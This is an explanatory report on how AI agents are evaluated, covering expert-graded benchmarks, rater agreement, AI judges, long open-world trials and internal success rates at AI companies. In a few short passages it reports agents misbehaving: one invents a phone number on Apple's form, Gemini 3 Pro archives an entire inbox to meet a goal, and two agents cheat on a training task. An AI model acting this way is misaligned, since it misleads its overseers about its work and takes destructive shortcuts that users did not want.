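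Some of this narrowing is statistical, because taking the best of three helps a model with erratic results more than a steady one. But the gain is useful in practice when a program can score the results and identify the best one, as it could here. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.739, at about $90 per run. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 at $16.50 per run, and its best of three averaged 0.772. Three runs of GPT-5.5 therefore cost little more than half as much as one run of Opus 4.7, and the best of them scored higher on average. The ranking reverses because the evaluation gave both models the same amount of time, even though their runs cost different amounts.

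## Experts as graders of finished work

In expert grading, people who do a kind of work professionally score the finished product. Evaluators use it when no program can reliably decide whether the work is good enough, as with a legal brief or a floor plan for a client. By contrast, a program could pick the best of three runs in AutoResearchEval because every task ended in a number. METR's staff graded AI-designed evaluations, and some researchers have graded AI attempts at their own research questions. Grading usually takes much less time than the task itself, so it is practical to test work that takes people days.

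Scores depend heavily on how evaluators organise the grading. In 2026, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on one benchmark, but graders accepted its work on only 6% of projects in another.

### Choosing the tasks and the comparison

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience submitted tasks from their own work, each consisting of a request, any files needed and the finished product. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, according to these professionals. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results come from a subset of 220.

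GDPval uses blinded pairwise grading. An expert in the occupation sees the request and two or more unlabelled products, and ranks them without knowing which one a person made. This keeps graders from marking work down because an AI produced it. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so its result on each task comes from nine comparisons.

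For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected whole projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The 240 projects include animated advertisements, 3D models and architectural plans, and took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. Graders compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They know which version is the reference, so the comparison isn't blinded. Three people grade each AI version, and the majority decides.

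Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, which are lists of criteria that graders mark one by one. They abandoned rubrics because a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. But rubrics show which requirements a product missed, and they suit work with many facts to check. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents.

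Maintainers of software projects already act as expert graders when they review each proposed change, or patch, before accepting it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that AI had written to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

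Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tested a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with O\*NET, the US Labor Department's list of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these tasks into 12,078 written assignments. Each assignment went to five of 41 models, and workers with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 based on what a manager would think of them. A 7 means the answer is just sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

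### How often graders agree

Rater agreement is how often independent graders give the same verdict on the same work. Raw agreement can be misleading, because graders who almost always reject will agree most of the time even if they decide at random. Suppose that two graders each accept 10 of 100 products at random. They should both accept about one product and both reject about 81, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

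κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if graders agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Invented example | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each grader accepts 10 of 100 | 82% | 90% | 0.44 |
| Each grader accepts 50 of 100 | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |

The graders in the second row agree less often, but their verdicts provide more evidence of a shared standard.

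The same problem affects the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on whether AI work was acceptable, but the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95.1% of the time. Individual graders probably accepted somewhat more than that, because work that only one of the three graders accepts counts as rejected. If they accepted 4.5%, chance agreement would be 91.4% and kappa about 0.35. Agreement was therefore high mostly because graders rarely accepted the work.

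Graders also judged which of two AI products was better, with a tie as a third option. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, so kappa was again about 0.35. The probability that two graders preferred opposite products was only 5.9%.

On GDPval, a verdict H is 1 if the grader prefers the AI's product, 0 if they prefer the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is

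1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The average was 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable for ordered verdicts like these, although statisticians have weighted versions of it for this purpose. If a model won about as often as it lost, random graders would reach 50% without ties, or 56% if they used all three verdicts equally. Kappa would then be between about 0.34 and 0.42.

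One expert's verdict on a product is therefore weak evidence. Averaging nearly 2,000 pairwise comparisons removes much of the noise, but random verdicts still pull every win rate towards 50%, which makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse.

METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. They rated those patches as 90% of the way to acceptance on average, so many of the rejections must have concerned minor points. To allow for these rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. But the 68% baseline comes from a sample of 47 patches, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put that model's score between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

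The MIT group collected just over 60,000 ratings for about 60,000 answers, or about one per answer, so its data can't show how often two workers would have agreed.

### Why the same models get such different scores

The scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since 2025, but they remain far apart.

| Model | GDPval: wins or ties | Remote Labor Index: acceptable projects |
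|---|---|---|
| Best model in the 2025 papers | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 15.8% |

OpenAI, which built GDPval, published the newer scores in *Introducing GPT-5.5* and so is reporting its own model's lead. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, published the newer index scores in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates this update to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. Part of the rise since 2025 comes from a better harness. The models in the update had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

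OpenAI has since moved to a version of GDPval with longer workflows from real projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models don't always do better, however. On an outside adaptation of GDPval, Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points behind the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings are calculated from pairwise results, and a gap of that size means the older model should win about 56% of their comparisons. GPT-6 Astra may have stopped too early, since it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45.

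A stricter standard can lower scores considerably. In the MIT ratings, which used the same models and tasks throughout, workers judged 60% of the answers at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's and 27% better than an average worker's. Work that loses a comparison on GDPval can still be usable. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases. They considered most of the rest usable but weaker.

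But graders on both benchmarks judge whether the AI's product is at least as good as a professional's, so the standard can't explain most of the gap between 85% and 6%. The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas the Remote Labor Index has many design, video and 3D projects that require an agent to operate graphical software and inspect the result. In 2025, the index's graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The index also leaves out some work that suits current models, such as back-end programming, because graders couldn't easily examine it on the project's website.

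The MIT tasks are biased in the opposite direction, because the study used GPT-4 to remove those on which a language model seemed unlikely to help. The 60% success rate therefore doesn't apply to all work, or even to all tasks in the occupations covered.

Missing context explains another part of the differences. GDPval requests contain nearly everything a worker needs to know, and experts considered 89% of them well specified. OpenAI also tested prompts that averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these shorter prompts because it had trouble working out the missing context.

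METR's maintainers, by contrast, judged patches by the conventions of projects they knew well. After METR's adjustment, they would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Averaged over five models, the share of patches they accepted was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. They rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because they were too wordy or ignored the project's style, even though they worked. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code in this respect than Anthropic's models did.

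The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. The human patches averaged only 17 lines, so the study shows a gap between tests and expert review on short jobs, but not how large that gap would be on long ones. METR also found that acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the leading models.

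Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found wrongly rejected patches for only one of the 27 problems it checked, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate several times higher.

Finally, reviewers spent very different amounts of time on the work. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a GDPval task for the first time, about a quarter of the time needed to do the task. On the Remote Labor Index, graders were allowed 20 minutes and used 11.4 on average. That is enough to reject a corrupted file or a video of the wrong length, but accepting a product takes longer because the grader has to check all of it. The short reviews were therefore better suited to the models of 2025,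 which failed almost everything, than to a model that succeeds on one project in six. Mazeika and colleagues expect to need more experienced graders and longer reviews as AI work becomes more complex.

The time needed for review also limits how much a user gains from a good score. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, who needed 404 minutes on average, and its work was better than theirs 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each product and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the speed-up is

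404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the expert could use some of the rejected work. It also leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

Even careful graders respond to presentation. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its layouts for errors before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 points. In the original comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A client who cares only about correct calculations might rank the two models differently than the graders did.

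### Does success fall as tasks get longer?

In the MIT data, success hardly depends on how long a task takes a person. For a task of t minutes, Mertens and colleagues estimate the chance p of an answer that is at least minimally sufficient as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ t

At a success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowers success by 6.6 percentage points. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is much steeper.

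| Human time | MIT tasks, all 41 models | METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 55% | 33% |

Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.08 on the MIT tasks, compared with 1.5 for Opus 4.5 on METR's suite. The MIT factor is well below 1.28, METR's cut-off for a meaningful time horizon.

Mertens and colleagues nevertheless calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is a shorter doubling time than METR measured, but on such a flat curve, a gain of about two percentage points in success is enough to double the length. The doubling time therefore describes the same progress as their estimate that success rises by 8 to 10 points a year. In a March 2026 version with about 17,000 ratings, they had estimated a slightly steeper curve and a doubling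 time of 3.8 months. The yearly gain in success was almost the same, at 8 to 11 points, so it is the more stable measure.

The researchers conclude that AI is improving on short and long tasks together, like a rising tide, more than it is suddenly becoming able to do one length of task after another, like a wave. If the trend continued, models would do 88 to 97% of these tasks at least minimally well by 2030. The researchers regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow.

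Some of the flatness may come from the method. The workers estimated how long each task takes, and random errors in those estimates flatten the curve. Inconsistent ratings flatten it too, and nobody can tell how inconsistent they were because each answer got only one rating. The data also mix occupations with different patterns. In about half of the job families, success fell measurably as tasks got longer, and in the others there was no clear relation.

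The Remote Labor Index supports the MIT result with better data on time, since the freelancers reported how long each project had taken them. The AI agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as human time increases. As examples of why, the Center for AI Safety notes that current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. On GDPval, however, win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily on longer ones. Length seems to be a useful guide to difficulty among similar tasks, especially in programming, but a poor one across different kinds of work.

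### AI models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators have tried to replace the experts with AI models. OpenAI's grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Chance agreement is 50 to 56%, so the AI grader's agreement above chance was a quarter to a third lower than the humans'. It agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models are biased towards their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access to grade them.

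The Center for AI Safety found a much larger error when it built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge was an agent that opened both products and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about as much of four earlier models' work as people had accepted, then used it to judge two new models.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
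|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it would have shown a roughly sixfold improvement from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, whereas people saw about a 2.5-fold one.

The researchers attribute this to the judge having the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A grader has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are still bad at using 3D software. The harness may have made the problem worse, because an AI critic had already reviewed the new models' work. The revisions it asked for may have removed the faults that an AI judge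 can see while leaving those that only a person would notice. The researchers haven't tested this explanation.

Their method of setting the threshold also left room for error, because a judge can accept the right number of products and still choose the wrong ones. An evaluator who needs absolute success rates would therefore have to collect human verdicts on each new generation of models, which would use up much of the money the AI judge was supposed to save.

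## Close study of a few real projects

Expert graders usually see only the finished product, so they can reject work without learning where the agent went wrong. Some researchers instead give an agent one real project that would take a person days or weeks, then read the record of what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

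Close studies of real projects have five typical features: the agent deals with live services and real people, the tasks are long and complex, there are only a few of them, people may help the agent past obstacles, and the findings come from reading the logs rather than from an average score. An evaluation can count without having all five. For example, a researcher at Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler. The agents worked in a closed test environment, but the evaluation counts because it was a single long project that people monitored and examined in detail.

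### Why benchmarks can mislead in both directions

Benchmarks can overstate ability because companies train models on the same kinds of easily scored tasks. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a platform for reinforcement learning. Kapoor and colleagues argue that models can therefore excel at a test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure.

But a benchmark can also make an agent look weaker than it is. A capable agent may fail a task because a website requires proof that the visitor is human. Someone can step in when this happens on a single project, but not every time it happens across hundreds of tasks. Long projects are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times; the compiler alone cost about $20,000. And a benchmark reports average performance, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to know the best an agent can do with ample money and some help, because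 that level of performance may soon become cheap and common.

Helping the agent makes sense for an early warning of this kind, but it would be misleading in a test of what a customer could expect from the same agent today.

### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues run such evaluations through a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). They choose long, real tasks that an agent could in theory complete, in areas where institutions would benefit from advance warning. The first task was to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already test programming, so the researchers were more interested in the rest of the job, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and its review.

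The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had full control of a virtual Mac and its own accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. Two rehearsals, which ended before any contact with Apple's review, exposed faults in the harness. The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating it and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. They logged all its actions, reasoning and screenshots, and checked on it once a day.

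The agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People had to intervene five times, and the researchers recorded why. They attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules or faulty infrastructure. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on security dialogs and requires a person to approve the release, and the harness crashed once. The fifth intervention was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found an access key in a hidden folder and carried on.

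Keeping track of earlier information is a large part of the ability to do a long task, so Kapoor and colleagues are too generous in calling this a failure of memory management rather than a gap in ability.

The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number on Apple's form instead of asking for the real one. Nobody noticed this during the run. The researchers suspect that their rule about avoidable requests encouraged it. Apple approved the app despite a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors, so its approval is weak evidence of quality.

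The run cost about $991. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The agent checked every five minutes, although the harness's default was every 30. Partway through, without being told to, it handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

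The researchers conclude that the agent came very close to automating the whole process. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way. The $25 cost makes that plausible, though spammers would still need people to get past Apple's security dialogs. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

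### Agents attempt unpublished research

The same group then tested agents on work with no clear end point. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent had to write its own paper on each question, and the original authors reviewed it as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

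One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when changes in the data have made a model for tabular data less accurate. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional compute credits.

| | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
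| Authors' overall score | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Authors' confidence in their verdict | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Share of the model budget used | just over a third | about 40% |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the authors' paper | 52 | 69 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

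According to the logs, the agent working on personality traits had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on results from small or artificial datasets. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that using a model's internal workings gave such a detector no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

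Both agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the authors made later. An internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

People helped with three things, none of which concerned the research itself. They repaired a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers to be more readable.

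To check whether the harness was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one. It did find real data of the right kind, but its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

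The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The negative result fits that view. But the AI reviewers raised similar objections, so bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections. Readers can check part of the evidence, but the team withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the still-unpublished question.

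Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 collaborators for predictions, which makes it harder to call the results obvious in hindsight. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen.

An older model had succeeded with the app, so the different results probably reflect the kind of work more than the quality of the model. The app project had a definite end, and the agent could see from Apple's forms what was missing. In the research projects, the agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or had only been tested poorly. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them, so the result describes agents in mid-2026.

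### A public trial that keeps running

The AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest, puts several agents together for months. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they all share a group chat. The organisers set a new open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity, every one to four weeks. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the agents pursued 16 goals in nine months, spending 20 to 80 hours on each.

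*My pitch for the AI Village* argues that such a trial is more likely to surface "unknown unknowns", behaviour that nobody thought to test for. The records contain many examples. To meet a goal of emptying its inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. According to AI Digest's public log, agents that were supposed to make a popular puzzle game spent most of 11 days on deployment bugs and login problems, though they also sent more than 120 marketing emails. However, an AI model writes the log's summaries, and a notice warns that they may contain mistakes.

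The Village is less useful for measuring progress. When the organisers repeated the charity fundraiser in 2026, newer agents raised less money than the 2025 ones had. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* rejects the conclusion that the older agents were better at fundraising, because the trial can't show why the totals differed. The same caution would have applied if the newer agents had raised more.

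### How little a single attempt says about success rates

One success proves that something is possible. It says very little about how often it would happen again. If an agent succeeds in all of n independent attempts, the lowest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

because an agent with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a record. If it fails every time, the highest compatible rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

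| Attempts | All succeed: true rate is at least | All fail: true rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |

The app trial therefore rules out only success rates below 5%. Showing that the rate is at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row, which would cost about $29,000 at the first run's price.

The two rejected papers are equally weak evidence of how often agents succeed. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a "weak accept". If that was right for each paper, both would still be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%).

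The logs reveal more about the failures than the count alone. In both main runs, the agents dropped their ideas after weak tests, and similar problems appeared in two pilot runs and in the run with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence of a common weakness in these agents. The cause is less certain. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or became locked into an early conclusion.

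### Selected successes, hidden help and changing conditions

The calculation also assumes that researchers report every attempt. If 20 groups each try a project with a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Readers who hear only about the successes will overestimate the odds. Selective reporting is especially easy with AI-written papers, because they are cheap to produce and a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. A workshop reviewed three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana, and one passed the acceptance threshold. If the developers had reported only that paper, the system's success rate would have appeared to be 100% instead of one in three.

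An agent's success can depend on help that is easy to miss, even when nobody hides it. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, in about a week for $1,100. The new version covered 94% of the original's functions. But the agent could check its work against the original's extensive tests, and existing software supplied much of the functionality. In another project, agents had to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Two agents working alone cheated, while one with human guidance succeeded. Anyone who read only about the success would have credited the agent with some of the humans' work.

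Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state exactly which ability they are testing, record when, why and how people intervene, and analyse and publish the logs. They also recommend rehearsing, using a second agent to watch for problems during the run, and reporting the cost. These measures deal well with hidden help but do much less about selection, because a group could follow all of them and still publish only its successes. Announcing each project before it starts would help more. In an essay with the same title, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues say they intend to publish their plans and to run a new evaluation every one or two months.

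Outsiders can use published logs to check what happened, but they can't repeat the trial. Apple may change its review process, and a later agent may find an account of the first trial online. Shadow evaluations avoid the second problem by using a new, unpublished question each time. But one question may be much easier than another, so an accepted paper next year wouldn't by itself show that agents had become better researchers.

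## Success rates from real work inside AI companies

A few attempts at a research project can show how agents fail, but measuring how often they succeed takes many more. AI companies have records of many such attempts because their researchers give agents work every day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI published success rates from its researchers' work in September and November 2026, and Google published similar figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model in the autumn. Anthropic instead publishes the share of its research work that its model leads.

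### How staff records become a success rate

Records of ordinary work don't include a list of tasks, measured human completion times or a scoring program, so the company has to add all three afterwards. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts the records into categories.

The company first has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and this choice affects the success rate. If an agent fails in two sessions and succeeds in a third after the researcher starts over, its success rate is 33% by session but 100% by project. OpenAI left out any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which suggests that it counts sessions, or tasks within sessions.

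OpenAI groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need, in ranges such as two to four hours. The classifier presumably makes these estimates too. If its estimates were as rough as METR assumes expert estimates are (80% within a factor of four), it would put a task from the middle of a range in the correct range only about a quarter of the time. Each published rate would then cover tasks of very different lengths, and success would appear to fall more slowly with length than it does.

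The classifier also needs evidence of how the work turned out, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 30 of 100 tasks succeeded, 35 failed and 35 were uncertain, the published rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Excluding uncertain tasks also favours work that is easy to check, so internal data share some of the bias of benchmarks.

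OpenAI's figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, and they can't include tasks that researchers do themselves. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. Agents could therefore succeed on most tasks researchers give them and still do only a small part of the research.

Finally, the company has to decide how to treat human help. In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success whether or not researchers had helped, and reported separately how often they had intervened. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents had succeeded at 40% of all tasks of that length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 20% without help.

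### OpenAI's results from March to October

In November, OpenAI put the emphasis on tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports, so readers can't simply add the November rates to the end of the September chart. The March and October figures both come from the November report, which makes them safer to compare.

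Applying METR's curve to these rates gives approximate time horizons. If tasks in the two ranges take 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. OpenAI rounded the rates to whole percentages, and because of that rounding alone, the doubling time could be anywhere from about four to six months. Secondary accounts of METR's November benchmark results give a doubling time of 3.6 months.

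These rates also help in judging OpenAI's September claim that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI meant a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Extending the October curve to a task of three eight-hour days gives a predicted success rate of about 17% without human help. The claim can still be true, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate.

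Success varied widely with the kind of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI, except those for technical questions and environments, which come from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
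| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the difference may come from task length, because answering a question usually takes a person less time than writing a serving system.

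Other evidence supports the high rate for technical questions. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of its main internal support channels, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments. Attendance at these also fell, and one team stopped holding its sessions.

OpenAI warns that some of the overall improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks involving inference code, shifting 10% of all tasks from inference code to monitoring would raise the average by 5.4 percentage points. To raise it by 23 points, as happened for two-to-four-hour tasks, researchers would have to shift 43% of all tasks.

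Some shift of this kind probably happened, since agents' output for monitoring and technical help grew noticeably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate. A change in the kinds of work therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though researchers may also have become better at picking suitable tasks within each kind.

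### What researchers would give up for their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026).

If a respondent would be equally happy with either side of the first trade, they value six people with agents as much as ten without. That implies each person does about 1.7 times as much useful work with agents. The computing question implies a factor of about 1.4 if a team's output is proportional to its computing power. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and no one had to make the trade. Losing agents would also disrupt researchers who have organised their work around them, so their answers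 may partly reflect dependence.

In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). This result does not show how much more work the researchers complete with the latest model.

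Researchers' actual usage is also high. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth. Running time reached 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. But researchers presumably don't pay for this themselves, and both spending and running time include failed attempts.

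The models' capabilities have grown far more steadily than agent use. Their scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while scores on Epoch's version have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The small difference is weak evidence that progress has accelerated, because the two versions combine different benchmarks and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version.

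In interviews, researchers said that humans came up with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers also complained about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop", low-quality output that people had to check closely.

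### Google's data and Anthropic's index

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses how far AI has automated research at Google DeepMind. It concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end. Some parts are becoming automated, but people remain involved. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough information to interpret them.

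Google's chart of agents' success on internal tasks closely resembles OpenAI's, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. This is compatible with Google's conclusion about research as a whole. Even if agents did half the work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the whole could go at most twice as fast.

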